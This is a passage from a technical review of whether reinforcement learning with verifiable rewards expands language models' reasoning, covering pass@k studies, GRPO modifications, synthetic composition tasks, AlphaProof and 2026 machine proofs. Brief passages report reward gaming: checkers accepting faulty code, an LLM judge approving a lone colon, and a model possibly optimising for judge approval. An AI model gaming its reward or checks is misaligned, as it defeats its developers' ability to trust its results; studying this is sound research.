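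The RL-trained models also solved hardly any problems that their starting models had missed. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed.

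Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more often, without adding new ways of reasoning. By contrast, they found that a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions outperformed its starting model, however many attempts each was given. Imitation let the small model learn methods from a stronger one, whereas RL trains a model only on its own attempts.

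Their own detailed results are less one-sided. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the starting model on MATH500 at 256 attempts. On a test set from Omni-MATH, a harder collection, three scored slightly higher and three lower. The decline is clearer when training continues, as in this GRPO run:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
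|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 steps produce most of the gain in first-attempt accuracy and barely lower pass@256. The next 300 steps raise accuracy on Omni-MATH by about 3 points and lower pass@256 by more than 4 points.

### Does longer training help?

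One reply to Yue and colleagues was that RLVR needs longer training. The team behind ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged RL, suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped before the models could really explore. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL found new reasoning patterns, but that its team also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

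Pass@256 fell as training went on in the table above, which seems to count against this reply, but that run is a better test of repetition than of long training on varied problems. Its 450 steps with 128 problems each amount to about 29 passes through the same 2,000 problems, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its questions only 1.6 times in 10,400 steps. The run shows that more steps alone are not enough, but ProRL's claim could still hold for a larger and broader set of problems.

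### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen and colleagues raise a different objection, that pass@k counts lucky answers. This is a serious problem on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of answering a given problem correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated this and checked some of the reasoning by hand. For problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, they checked whether at least one of its right answers came from correct reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the starting model had correct reasoning for 24 of 25 problems and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems whose answers seemed easy to guess. The starting model then had correct reasoning for 5 of 6 hard problems, leaving out one unclear case, and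 the RL-trained model for 4 of 6.

These samples are small, and the checking may have been generous. One of the two starting-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct reaches the right answer only because two arithmetic errors cancel. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all of four given items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The method and the answer, 73, are right, but a teacher would not give the solution full marks.

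Wen and colleagues propose counting an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL beat its starting model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The same RL-trained model was one of the two strong models that fell behind their starting models on AIME 2024 in Yue and colleagues' tests, so the result depends heavily on what counts as a solution.

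They also explain why a reward for answers should improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. If α is higher than β and the groups are large, they prove that sound reasoning has a positive average advantage under GRPO and faulty reasoning a negative one. Suppose 30% of attempts reason soundly, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.2:

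mean reward = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.49

average advantage of sound reasoning = (0.9 − 0.41) / 0.49 = +1.0

average advantage of faulty reasoning = (0.2 − 0.41) / 0.49 = −0.4

This is only true on average. A faulty attempt that reaches the right answer by luck has an advantage of +1.2, the same as a sound attempt that reaches it, and in this example a third of the right answers come from faulty attempts. The theorem also assumes that the model sometimes reasons soundly about the question, so it doesn't show that RLVR can find a method the model never uses.

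The measure can also mislead, because it requires reasoning to be complete as well as accurate. The judge may fail a correct solution that skips steps, which would favor a model that has learned to write out its work. Luck is also a poor explanation for the programming results, because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by chance, and Yue and colleagues found that starting models caught up there too. The evidence on programming is mixed, however, since Wen and colleagues cite another group's RL-trained model that kept its lead on a recent set of problems. Lucky answers probably account for part of the starting models' success on AIME, but not for the whole pattern.

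### How rare solutions disappear

Training on a correct reward should not make a model lose solutions. Under the formula for p* in the section on summaries, every right answer becomes more probable, even one that starts with a probability of one in a million. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the losses to the small number of answers the model samples in practice.

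The problems at risk are those that the starting model solves rarely but not never, roughly between 0.2% and 10% of the time. Many of them count as solved at pass@256, yet seldom produce a right answer during training:

| Starting model's success rate | Chance that 8 training attempts all fail | Chance of a success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98.4% | 40% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 92% |
| 5% | 66.3% | over 99.9% |
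| 10% | 43.0% | over 99.9% |

When every answer in a group is wrong, none is rewarded, so the group does no direct harm. But all questions share the same parameters, so training on easier questions makes the model favor its usual approaches more strongly on harder ones too. If a rare solution becomes too unlikely before the model samples it, training never gets a chance to reinforce it. Raising the temperature after training is unlikely to help much. When Yue and colleagues raised an RL-trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the starting model's, pass@k improved only slightly and remained below the starting model's.

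Zhou tested this explanation by changing GRPO. The starting model writes eight answers to each question. If none is right, a KL penalty replaces the reward for that question and holds the model near its original behaviour; otherwise, training proceeds as usual. In three training runs on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this improved both first-attempt accuracy and pass@256 compared with ordinary GRPO. As predicted, ordinary GRPO lost the ability to solve problems that the model had rarely solved before, while the modified version kept it.

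Zhou shows that the shrinkage is at least partly a side effect of how researchers run GRPO, but does not claim that the change teaches a model anything new. An RL-trained model that falls behind at 256 attempts may have lost old solutions, whether or not it gained new ones.

The number of answers per question also matters. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group will change the model without containing a particular rare solution. If the model is right with probability μ and uses the rare solution with probability τ, the chance for a group of N answers is

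(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance that the rare solution is absent. The other two subtract the cases where the answers are all right or all wrong, because those groups leave the model unchanged. With μ = 50% and τ = 2%, the result is 48% for two answers, 84% for eight, 52% for 32 and 8% for 128. The practical sizes in between are the most dangerous, because very small groups often leave the model unchanged and very large ones usually include the rare solution.

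Plyusov and colleagues therefore shrink the update for questions that the model mostly gets right. They multiply each answer's advantage by a power of the share of wrong answers to that question. With eight answers per question, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 70.3% pass@256 in mathematics, compared with 64.1% for ordinary GRPO, without extra sampling.

### Learning from problems the model always fails

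Keeping rare solutions still leaves the problems that the starting model never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, deal with them by bringing in a teacher. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. Give the model 256 attempts at every training problem, and sort the problems by how many attempts it needs for its first success.
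2. Choose 10 problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it does not solve in 256. Train the model to imitate a teacher's solutions to these 20.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include some hard ones and enough solvable ones to provide a signal.

After three rounds on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, pass@256 averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

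This is good evidence that combining imitation with RL can extend what a model solves, but not that RL can do it alone. The teacher's solutions were for exactly the problems where RL had no signal, and Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model adds abilities. But three rounds use only 60 solutions, far too few to cover the methods needed for three benchmarks. The teacher was told to try several approaches in its solutions and check its work, so the model may mainly have learned those habits and then used them on other problems during RL.

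A different approach is to give partial credit. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn a description of a programming task into a formal specification, a precise statement of which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. The specifications were in Lean, a language whose software can check proofs. An output earned 0.1 if it did not compile, 0.2 if it compiled but failed its tests, and usually 1 if it passed every check.

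With partial credit, rewards can differ within a group even when every attempt fails. For the larger, 27-billion-parameter model, 37% of the groups for this task contained no fully correct specification. A reward of 0 or 1 would have scored every specification in those groups 0, and the model would have learned nothing from them. Under partial credit, the rewards differed in 88% of those groups, so the model could still learn which failures were closer to success.

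Wang and colleagues then compared this model before and after RL on 300 new tasks:

| Specifications solved | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Within 256 attempts | 85.7% | 96.3% |
| Only by this version | 1 task | 33 tasks |

After RL, the model solved 88.2% of the tasks in eight attempts, more than it had solved in 256 attempts before RL. The starting model was still improving with more attempts and might have caught up on some tasks with thousands. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the starting models were ahead long before 256 attempts. Long training does not explain the difference, because RL took only 208 steps here.

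Other language models judged part of each specification's quality, both in the reward and in the final test, so the trained model may have learned to write specifications that those models rate highly rather than better ones. That is unlikely to explain most of the 33-to-1 result, because human experts confirmed 90 of 100 accepted specifications. The trained model also did much better on an outside benchmark that compares each specification with one written by experts.

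The starting model is a bigger concern. It had already imitated about 19,500 examples, which had badly damaged its other abilities. Its score on AIME 2025 fell from 84.1% to 31.0%, then recovered to 69.3% during RL, although RL included no competition mathematics. Some of the 33 newly solved tasks may therefore reflect general reasoning ability that the model lost during imitation and then regained. The original model could not have had the whole skill, though, since it solved only 14.3% of the tasks in four attempts. As Wang and colleagues note, ProRL also reported the largest expansions where the starting model was weak.

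### Following the logarithm of success

The experiments so far change the data, the reward or the sampling. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* instead changes how much each problem counts. As the first section explained, ordinary RL maximises the average of p, the model's chance of solving a problem, while maximum likelihood maximises the average of log p. Ordinary RL therefore follows the gradient ∇p, and maximum likelihood follows

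∇log p = ∇p / p

Dividing by p gives hard problems their extra weight. A standard series shows how this relates to repeated attempts:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail, which is 1 minus pass@k. Taking the gradient of both sides gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary RL keeps only the first term, so it optimizes first-attempt accuracy alone, while the full series also rewards solving a problem at least once in many attempts. The series adds up to ∇p / p because the gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹∇p. The factor k cancels the 1/k in front of each term, leaving ∇p × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …], and the bracket sums to 1/p.

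Nobody can compute infinitely many terms from a finite number of attempts. But stopping after T terms gives a weight of [1 − (1 − p)ᵀ]/p, and the paper's method, MaxRL, estimates this from about T answers per question. GRPO has a weight of its own because it divides by the standard deviation:

| Chance of solving the problem | Ordinary RL | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 terms | Full log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
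| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO also gives hard problems more weight than average ones, but it gives the same extra weight to problems the model nearly always solves. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggests that this may contribute to the decline in pass@k when the training set contains many easy problems.

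MaxRL is a one-line change to GRPO. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then divides by that mean instead of the standard deviation. In a group of four with one right answer, the right answer's advantage is +3 and each wrong answer's is −1, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO. With three right answers, MaxRL's advantages are +0.33 for each right answer and −1 for the wrong one.

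The paper also proves that ∇log p equals the ordinary likelihood gradient averaged over the model's successful attempts. Maximising log p therefore trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, with every problem counting equally however rarely the model solves it. This resembles the filtering described in the section on headlines, except that the model keeps producing new examples as it improves.

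The paper tested MaxRL on two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using about 50,000 mathematics problems and 16 answers per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's first-attempt accuracy on four benchmarks. With many attempts, it outperformed both GRPO and the starting model in seven of the eight comparisons. In a smaller experiment that trained repeatedly on the same school problems, GRPO reached its peak accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL learned more slowly but overtook GRPO after about 30 passes and kept improving.

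These results are the most direct challenge to Yue and colleagues' conclusion, because the models had no teacher or partial credit. At least for small models, an RL-trained model does not necessarily fall behind its starting model at large k. But the tests counted only final answers, so Wen and colleagues' objection about luck applies to these scores too.

MaxRL also doesn't help when every answer in a group fails, because there is no success to imitate and the gradient is zero. Giving hard problems more weight is not always better, either. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies objectives with weights of 1/p^γ, where γ = 0 is ordinary RL and γ = 1 is maximum likelihood. A high γ makes the updates noisier, because the update direction for a hard problem may come from a single successful attempt. Zheng shows that the best γ depends on this noise, on how easily training can improve performance on each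 problem, and on the score the developer cares about. A developer who wants first-attempt accuracy may do better with γ below 1.

That single success may also be lucky. Suppose the model reasons soundly about a hard question in 1% of its attempts. Sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time, and faulty reasoning gives it 2% of the time. Just over two-thirds of the model's right answers then come from faulty reasoning. Full log-likelihood training would give this question about 35 times the weight it has under ordinary RL, even though most of the answers it reinforced would be lucky.

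## Artificial tasks and machine-checked proofs: abilities the training data did not contain

Outsiders do not know exactly what text went into Qwen or Llama, so in the mathematics experiments, a starting model that solves a competition problem once in 256 attempts may have been trained on the solution. Running more attempts cannot settle whether it was. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by inventing a task that no website contains and teaching the model its basic parts themselves, or by using problems that nobody has ever solved.

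### Combining functions the model already knows

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines 25 small functions that alter a string of letters, with meaningless names such as func_16. One removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, so applying them in that order turns "hello" into "oleh". The model has to predict the output given only the function names and the input.

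Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, first had to learn the functions. It worked through examples with each function's code in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts and trained the model to imitate those answers, so that it had to remember what each function did. They then split the functions into two groups, trained the model on combinations from one group and tested it on combinations from the other, so that it could not rely on memorised pairs.

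The second stage used either RL or repeated imitation, in which the model attempts the problems, learns to copy its own correct answers and tries again:

| Second stage of training | Accuracy, two functions | Accuracy, three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Repeated imitation on two functions | 15% | 2.6% at best |
| RL on two functions | 64% | 27% |

RL on two-function problems also raised accuracy on four-function problems from about 1% to 15%. With RL on only single functions, the model became about 90% accurate on them but did not learn to combine them.

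The gap between RL and imitation is surprisingly large, since both learned from the model's own answers to the same problems. One possible reason is that imitation filters out the failed answers, which are the evidence against a bad method, as in the two-armed machine example from the section on headlines. A model that applies only one of the two functions is still right whenever the other leaves the string unchanged, and imitation copies that lucky answer without learning from the failures. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, which used an invented system of symbol-rewriting rules, reports a similar pattern. The gains from imitating successes came early and then levelled off, while RL went on to solve problems that the starting model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

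The effect of allowing more attempts per problem depended on difficulty. On one- and two-function problems, the RL-trained model's lead shrank as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues had found on public benchmarks. On five-function problems, its lead grew from 4 percentage points on the first attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. Under the pass@k formula, the gap is expected to widen when both models have very low success rates, so the growing lead doesn't prove that the RL-trained model reasons in a new way. But it does meet the requirement that a gain persist at a specific, large number of attempts.

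The skill also carried over to Countdown, the number puzzle from the section on soft Q-learning. A model that had learned only the basics of Countdown solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers. RL on string combinations, without any Countdown problems, raised this to 35%, compared with 20% for RL on single string functions. A model with the string training but without the Countdown basics failed completely.

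Llama's training data certainly included a great deal of computer code, in which one function often takes another's output, so the idea of combining functions was not new. But before RL on combinations, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems did not account for the nesting at all. Afterwards every answer did, and the most common failure was a mistake within a single function. RL seems to have taught the model to apply an idea from its earlier training to functions it had only just learned. The skill is also limited, since the model solved 64% of two-function problems but only 27% of three-function problems. If errors were independent, 64% on two functions would imply 80% per function and 51% on three.

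### Training problems just beyond the model's reach

Yuan and colleagues controlled what their model learned about the strings but not what was in Llama's earlier training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all the training data. They trained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems, each needing between 2 and 10 operations, and then applied GRPO to problems of various lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which excludes the lucky guesses that complicated the AIME results.

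On the familiar problems, RL improved first-attempt accuracy but never pass@128. But the starting model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, and RL on these raised pass@128 both at that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the starting model almost never solved. The gains faded when the training problems were too far beyond the model's range. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems at the model's "edge of competence", which it fails on the first attempt but solves within many attempts.

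This may reconcile the two sides of the pass@k dispute. School and competition mathematics is common on the internet, so a starting model given hundreds of attempts has little left to gain from training with rewards. The explanation also fits the string results, though a 100-million-parameter model trained only on word problems is very different from Qwen.

A second experiment varied the pretraining data. The data included problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but any problems in another setting, such as teachers in a school, had only two operations. RL then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL could not extend the model's reasoning to that setting. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Zhang and colleagues call this sparse exposure, but 1% of the 10 billion pretraining tokens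 is about 100 million, so the model needed many simple examples before RL could build on them.

More imitation before RL can also help. Zhang and colleagues tried "mid-training", an extra round of imitation on problems with 11 to 14 operations before RL. With the same total compute, the combination beat RL alone by 10.8% on the longest problems. Spending most of the compute on imitation and a little on RL gave the best first-attempt accuracy at 11 to 14 operations, while spending most of it on RL helped with the longest problems.

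### From no successes in 128 attempts to nearly all

GRPO has nothing to reinforce when a model never succeeds. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for a way around this in *RL Grokking Recipe*, using a collection of artificial programming tasks called DELTA. One group of tasks comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a small programming language for the factories, in which one kind of instruction reads and removes tape from the front and another adds tape to the end. In the main test, the factory had to accept any robot whose tape contained a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

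Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Taken together, those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 0.02%. Ordinary GRPO made no progress. Training succeeded in two steps:

1. For about 100 steps, the reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. Scores rose and then stalled, and almost no program passed every case.
2. The reward then changed to 1 for passing every case and 0 otherwise. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed. Accuracy then shot up, and the final model solved essentially every test problem.

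Sun and colleagues call the sudden jump "grokking", a term for a network that appears to learn nothing for a long time and then generalises abruptly. The long wait is easier to understand when counted in attempts. Each training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts each, so 450 steps amount to about 346,000 attempts. RL of this kind is a very large search that can find and reinforce successes far too rare to appear in an ordinary pass@128 test. But the search needed a better starting point, which the partial credit supplied.

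The recipe failed on a harder Manufactoria task called PREPEND. The model's partial-credit score rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a fully correct program. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with practice on easier tasks. The model nearly mastered the original task after practising matching colour patterns, but not after practising reading the colours as binary numbers, which was about equally difficult.

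In another set of DELTA tasks, the model must write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After RL on six separate features, such as gravity or a moving box, it solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two features, compared with almost none before. This seems to contradict the string experiment, where RL on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. It also differs from *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier test on mathematics, where RL often brought models above 69% accuracy on separate skills but helped little when a problem required two skills together. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine because the model can merge two pieces of program, whereas a mathematics problem may need a new strategy. Accuracy stayed near zero on simulation problems that required a new idea, such as recognising a starting position that makes the ball repeat its path forever.

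### Who has to provide the first combinations?

Most follow-up studies find that a model must know the separate skills before RL can combine them (e.g. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, 2025). They differ on whether the model must also have imitated some combinations beforehand.

*Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of problems in finite-field arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. RL greatly improved accuracy on chains of three to five parts for models that had first imitated examples with two linked parts. It did not help models that had learned only the separate parts. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this is in tension with the string experiment.

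Ma and Anand report an even more negative result in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. Their models wrote programs that transform coloured grids, using 119 basic operations. Through imitation, the models learned to combine operations from a handful of examples without shortcuts, but not from ten times as much data with shortcuts. RL then preserved the depth to which the models could combine operations but did not extend it.

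The difference may lie in how far the starting models were from their first success. Yuan and colleagues trained on two-function problems, which their model already solved some of the time. *Select and Improve* started with chains of at least three parts, which may have been too hard for a model that had never seen chains of two. If so, the failure does not show that models must always imitate examples of combinations first. This explains Ma and Anand's result less easily, because their models had already learned to combine operations and RL still did not teach them deeper combinations.

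Even on a task that RL can learn, some solution structures are harder than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, drew each Countdown solution as a tree showing which numbers the model combined first. RL-trained models could solve problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, and problems whose trees had new shapes. They learned balanced trees before lopsided ones, and remained unreliable when most of the operations were in the right-hand branch.

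*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics by linking pairs of existing problems, so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. On chains of three problems, longer than any in training, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% after training on these pairs and 40% after RL on the separate problems. A 30-billion-parameter model solved 78% and 58%. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with linked questions, but scores on standard tests also rose. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that practice on combined tasks improved the separate skills, while practice on separate skills might not be enough for combined tasks.

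### How AlphaProof learns from Lean

All of these tasks are small, and people designed them to be solvable. Formal mathematics allows an equally strict check on problems that experts find hard. In Lean, a proof-checking language, a mathematician states a theorem and then gives the steps of a proof. To prove that n² + n is always even, they might first treat even and odd n separately. Lean checks that this step is valid and returns the two smaller statements left to prove. It accepts the proof only when none are left, so a model can't earn the reward by guessing a final answer.

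Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on this signal. The system is modelled on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its network has 3 billion parameters and had already learned from code, mathematical text and human-written Lean proofs. Training then ran in a loop:

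1. A language model translates about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. Because each can have many translations, this gave 80 million statements.
2. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement. The network proposes steps, a search program follows the most promising ones, and Lean rejects any that are invalid.
3. When Lean accepts a complete proof or disproof, the network trains on it and becomes more likely to propose such steps.
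4. The improved network tries again, and can now prove some statements that had defeated it.

The translations do not have to be accurate, because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement, and if it is false, AlphaProof can learn from disproving it. Human proofs in Lean are scarce, so the translated problems give the model far more practice than imitating those proofs could.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants of the target problem and ran the same loop on them until it could prove the original. The variants serve much the same purpose as partial credit in DELTA, because some will be easy enough to solve, and solving them helps the system prove the original.

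At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system for geometry, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Neither system solved the other two, which were on combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that together the systems scored as many points as a silver medallist. This comparison somewhat overstates the systems' ability, because people translated the problems into Lean for them and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

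The problems were new, so AlphaProof could not have copied the solutions. It did not outperform the best human contestants, but it found formal proofs that no person had written for it to imitate. RL was central to this result, which also depended on the earlier imitation training and on search. The search finds proofs that the network alone would seldom write, and training on those proofs makes the network better at guiding the next search.

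### Open problems solved in 2026

The strongest evidence that models can go beyond their training text comes from problems with no known solution. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Most results took an average of about three hours of the computing that ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's top subscription service, uses for thinking. If each group answers roughly one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried.

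On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that the formulas for larger tables have many more terms but still differ only in their signs. The determinant can be computed quickly, but the conjecture implies that the permanent can't, at least using only additions and multiplications, because the number of operations must eventually outgrow every fixed power of the table's size.

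The best earlier result was far weaker. For more than forty years, nobody had proved that the permanent of a table with m rows needs more than about m² log m operations, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Anthropic's proof is 70 pages long, with about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's followed less than four hours later, with 440,000 lines. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, and that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur said the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

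On these problems the models did better than everyone whose work they had learned from, since none of those people had a proof, and that settles the matter by one of the standards in the first section. Voting among copied answers, which helped the chess models, could not have produced these proofs, because there were no correct answers to copy.

### How much of this is due to reward training?

The proofs do not show which part of the training made them possible. A larger model, better pretraining or a longer search could each have contributed. A model trained only to imitate can also produce new text. In experiments by Abreu and colleagues, such a model could answer questions even when no single expert knew all the facts needed. A mathematical proof may similarly combine methods from papers that nobody had read together.

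The companies have revealed more about the results than about the training. According to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026), Anthropic says an internal research version of Claude found the result, wrote the paper and produced the Lean code, while staff helped improve the presentation. OpenAI has given the number of problems and the approximate computing time. Neither company has published the relevant comparison, how the same model did on the same problems before RL, and outsiders cannot run it because they do not have the models. Researchers have challenged OpenAI over this secrecy, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

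RL could matter a lot even if it taught the models no new kind of step, because gains in reliability compound over a long proof, as in the five-step example in the first section. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 50-step proof about once in 55 million attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13 attempts. A perfect checker such as Lean could identify the correct proof in either case, but only the second search is practical.

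This makes it plausible that RL contributed a lot to the 2026 proofs, and the published work on AlphaProof and the artificial tasks supports this. But none of this evidence measures how much RL contributed. Measuring that would require running the model from just before RL on the same 4,000 problems, with the same tools and computing budget.

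## When the reward is wrong: false answer keys and gamed checks

Reward training avoids the mistakes in human text only if answers are marked correctly, and few checkers are as strict as Lean. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of marking errors. Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly fail by rejecting right answers, for instance by not recognising 0.5 as 1/2. One audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were right. Tests for computer programs more often fail by accepting faulty code, and language models acting as judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon.

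Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended problem. An audit of five formal benchmarks found some statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

A developer who stops training a model to imitate errors can still reintroduce them through the reward. The harm depends more on whether the errors follow a pattern than on how many there are.

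### Random marking errors

Suppose a checker accepts right answers at rate a and wrong answers at rate b, and its mistakes are otherwise random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the direction of training depends on the difference:

J = a − b

A perfect checker has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0. J is negative if the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

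If the model answers a question correctly with probability q, its average reward is

q × a + (1 − q) × b = b + J × q

When J is positive, the expected reward rises with q, so the model still gets the most reward by always being right. When J is negative, it gets the most by always being wrong. When J is zero, the reward favors neither right nor wrong answers.

The size of J affects the speed of learning. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, GRPO's average advantages with large groups are

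right answers: (a − b − J × q) / σ = J × (1 − q) / σ

wrong answers: (b − b − J × q) / σ = −J × q / σ

Take a checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and a question that the model gets wrong half the time:

| | Perfect checker | Checker with J = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.497 |
| Average advantage if right | +1 | +0.503 |
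| Average advantage if wrong | −1 | −0.503 |

The model learns about half as fast as it would with error-free rewards, so it needs about twice as many updates. Rad and colleagues give the same rule of thumb, but it is accurate only for questions of medium difficulty. If the model is right 10% of the time, the same formula gives 31% of that error-free speed, because wrongly accepted answers then outnumber correct ones.

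Rad and colleagues summarise their result as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors delay learning without changing where it ends up. The result assumes training without a KL penalty. In the 70/30 example with β = 0.5, a correct reward raised the probability of the right answer to 94.5%. Random errors with J = 0.5 halve the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers, which lowers the optimum to 86.4%, and more training would not close that gap.

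### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues checked the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping some of the marks at random. They ran each setting five times, without a KL penalty. The starting model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt:

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
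| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved whenever J was positive, even when the checker rejected 70% of correct programs. At J = −0.1, the checker was only slightly worse than a coin toss, but the model lost nearly all its ability. The limit on answer length may have caused part of that collapse. Rad and colleagues note that a deteriorating model may write answers that exceed the limit, and their software scored those answers zero, which would have lowered J further.

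The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because 87% of the programs were wrong to begin with, so a checker that accepts 70% of wrong programs rewards many of them in each group. The standard deviation of the rewards is then 0.44, compared with 0.19 for the checker that errs only by rejecting right programs, and the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong programs is less than half as large.

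These results support the claim about the direction of learning better than the claim about its final outcome. Training stopped after 1,410 updates, when even the model with J = 0.7 was 2 points behind the model trained with clean rewards. Rad and colleagues say they can't tell whether it would have caught up.

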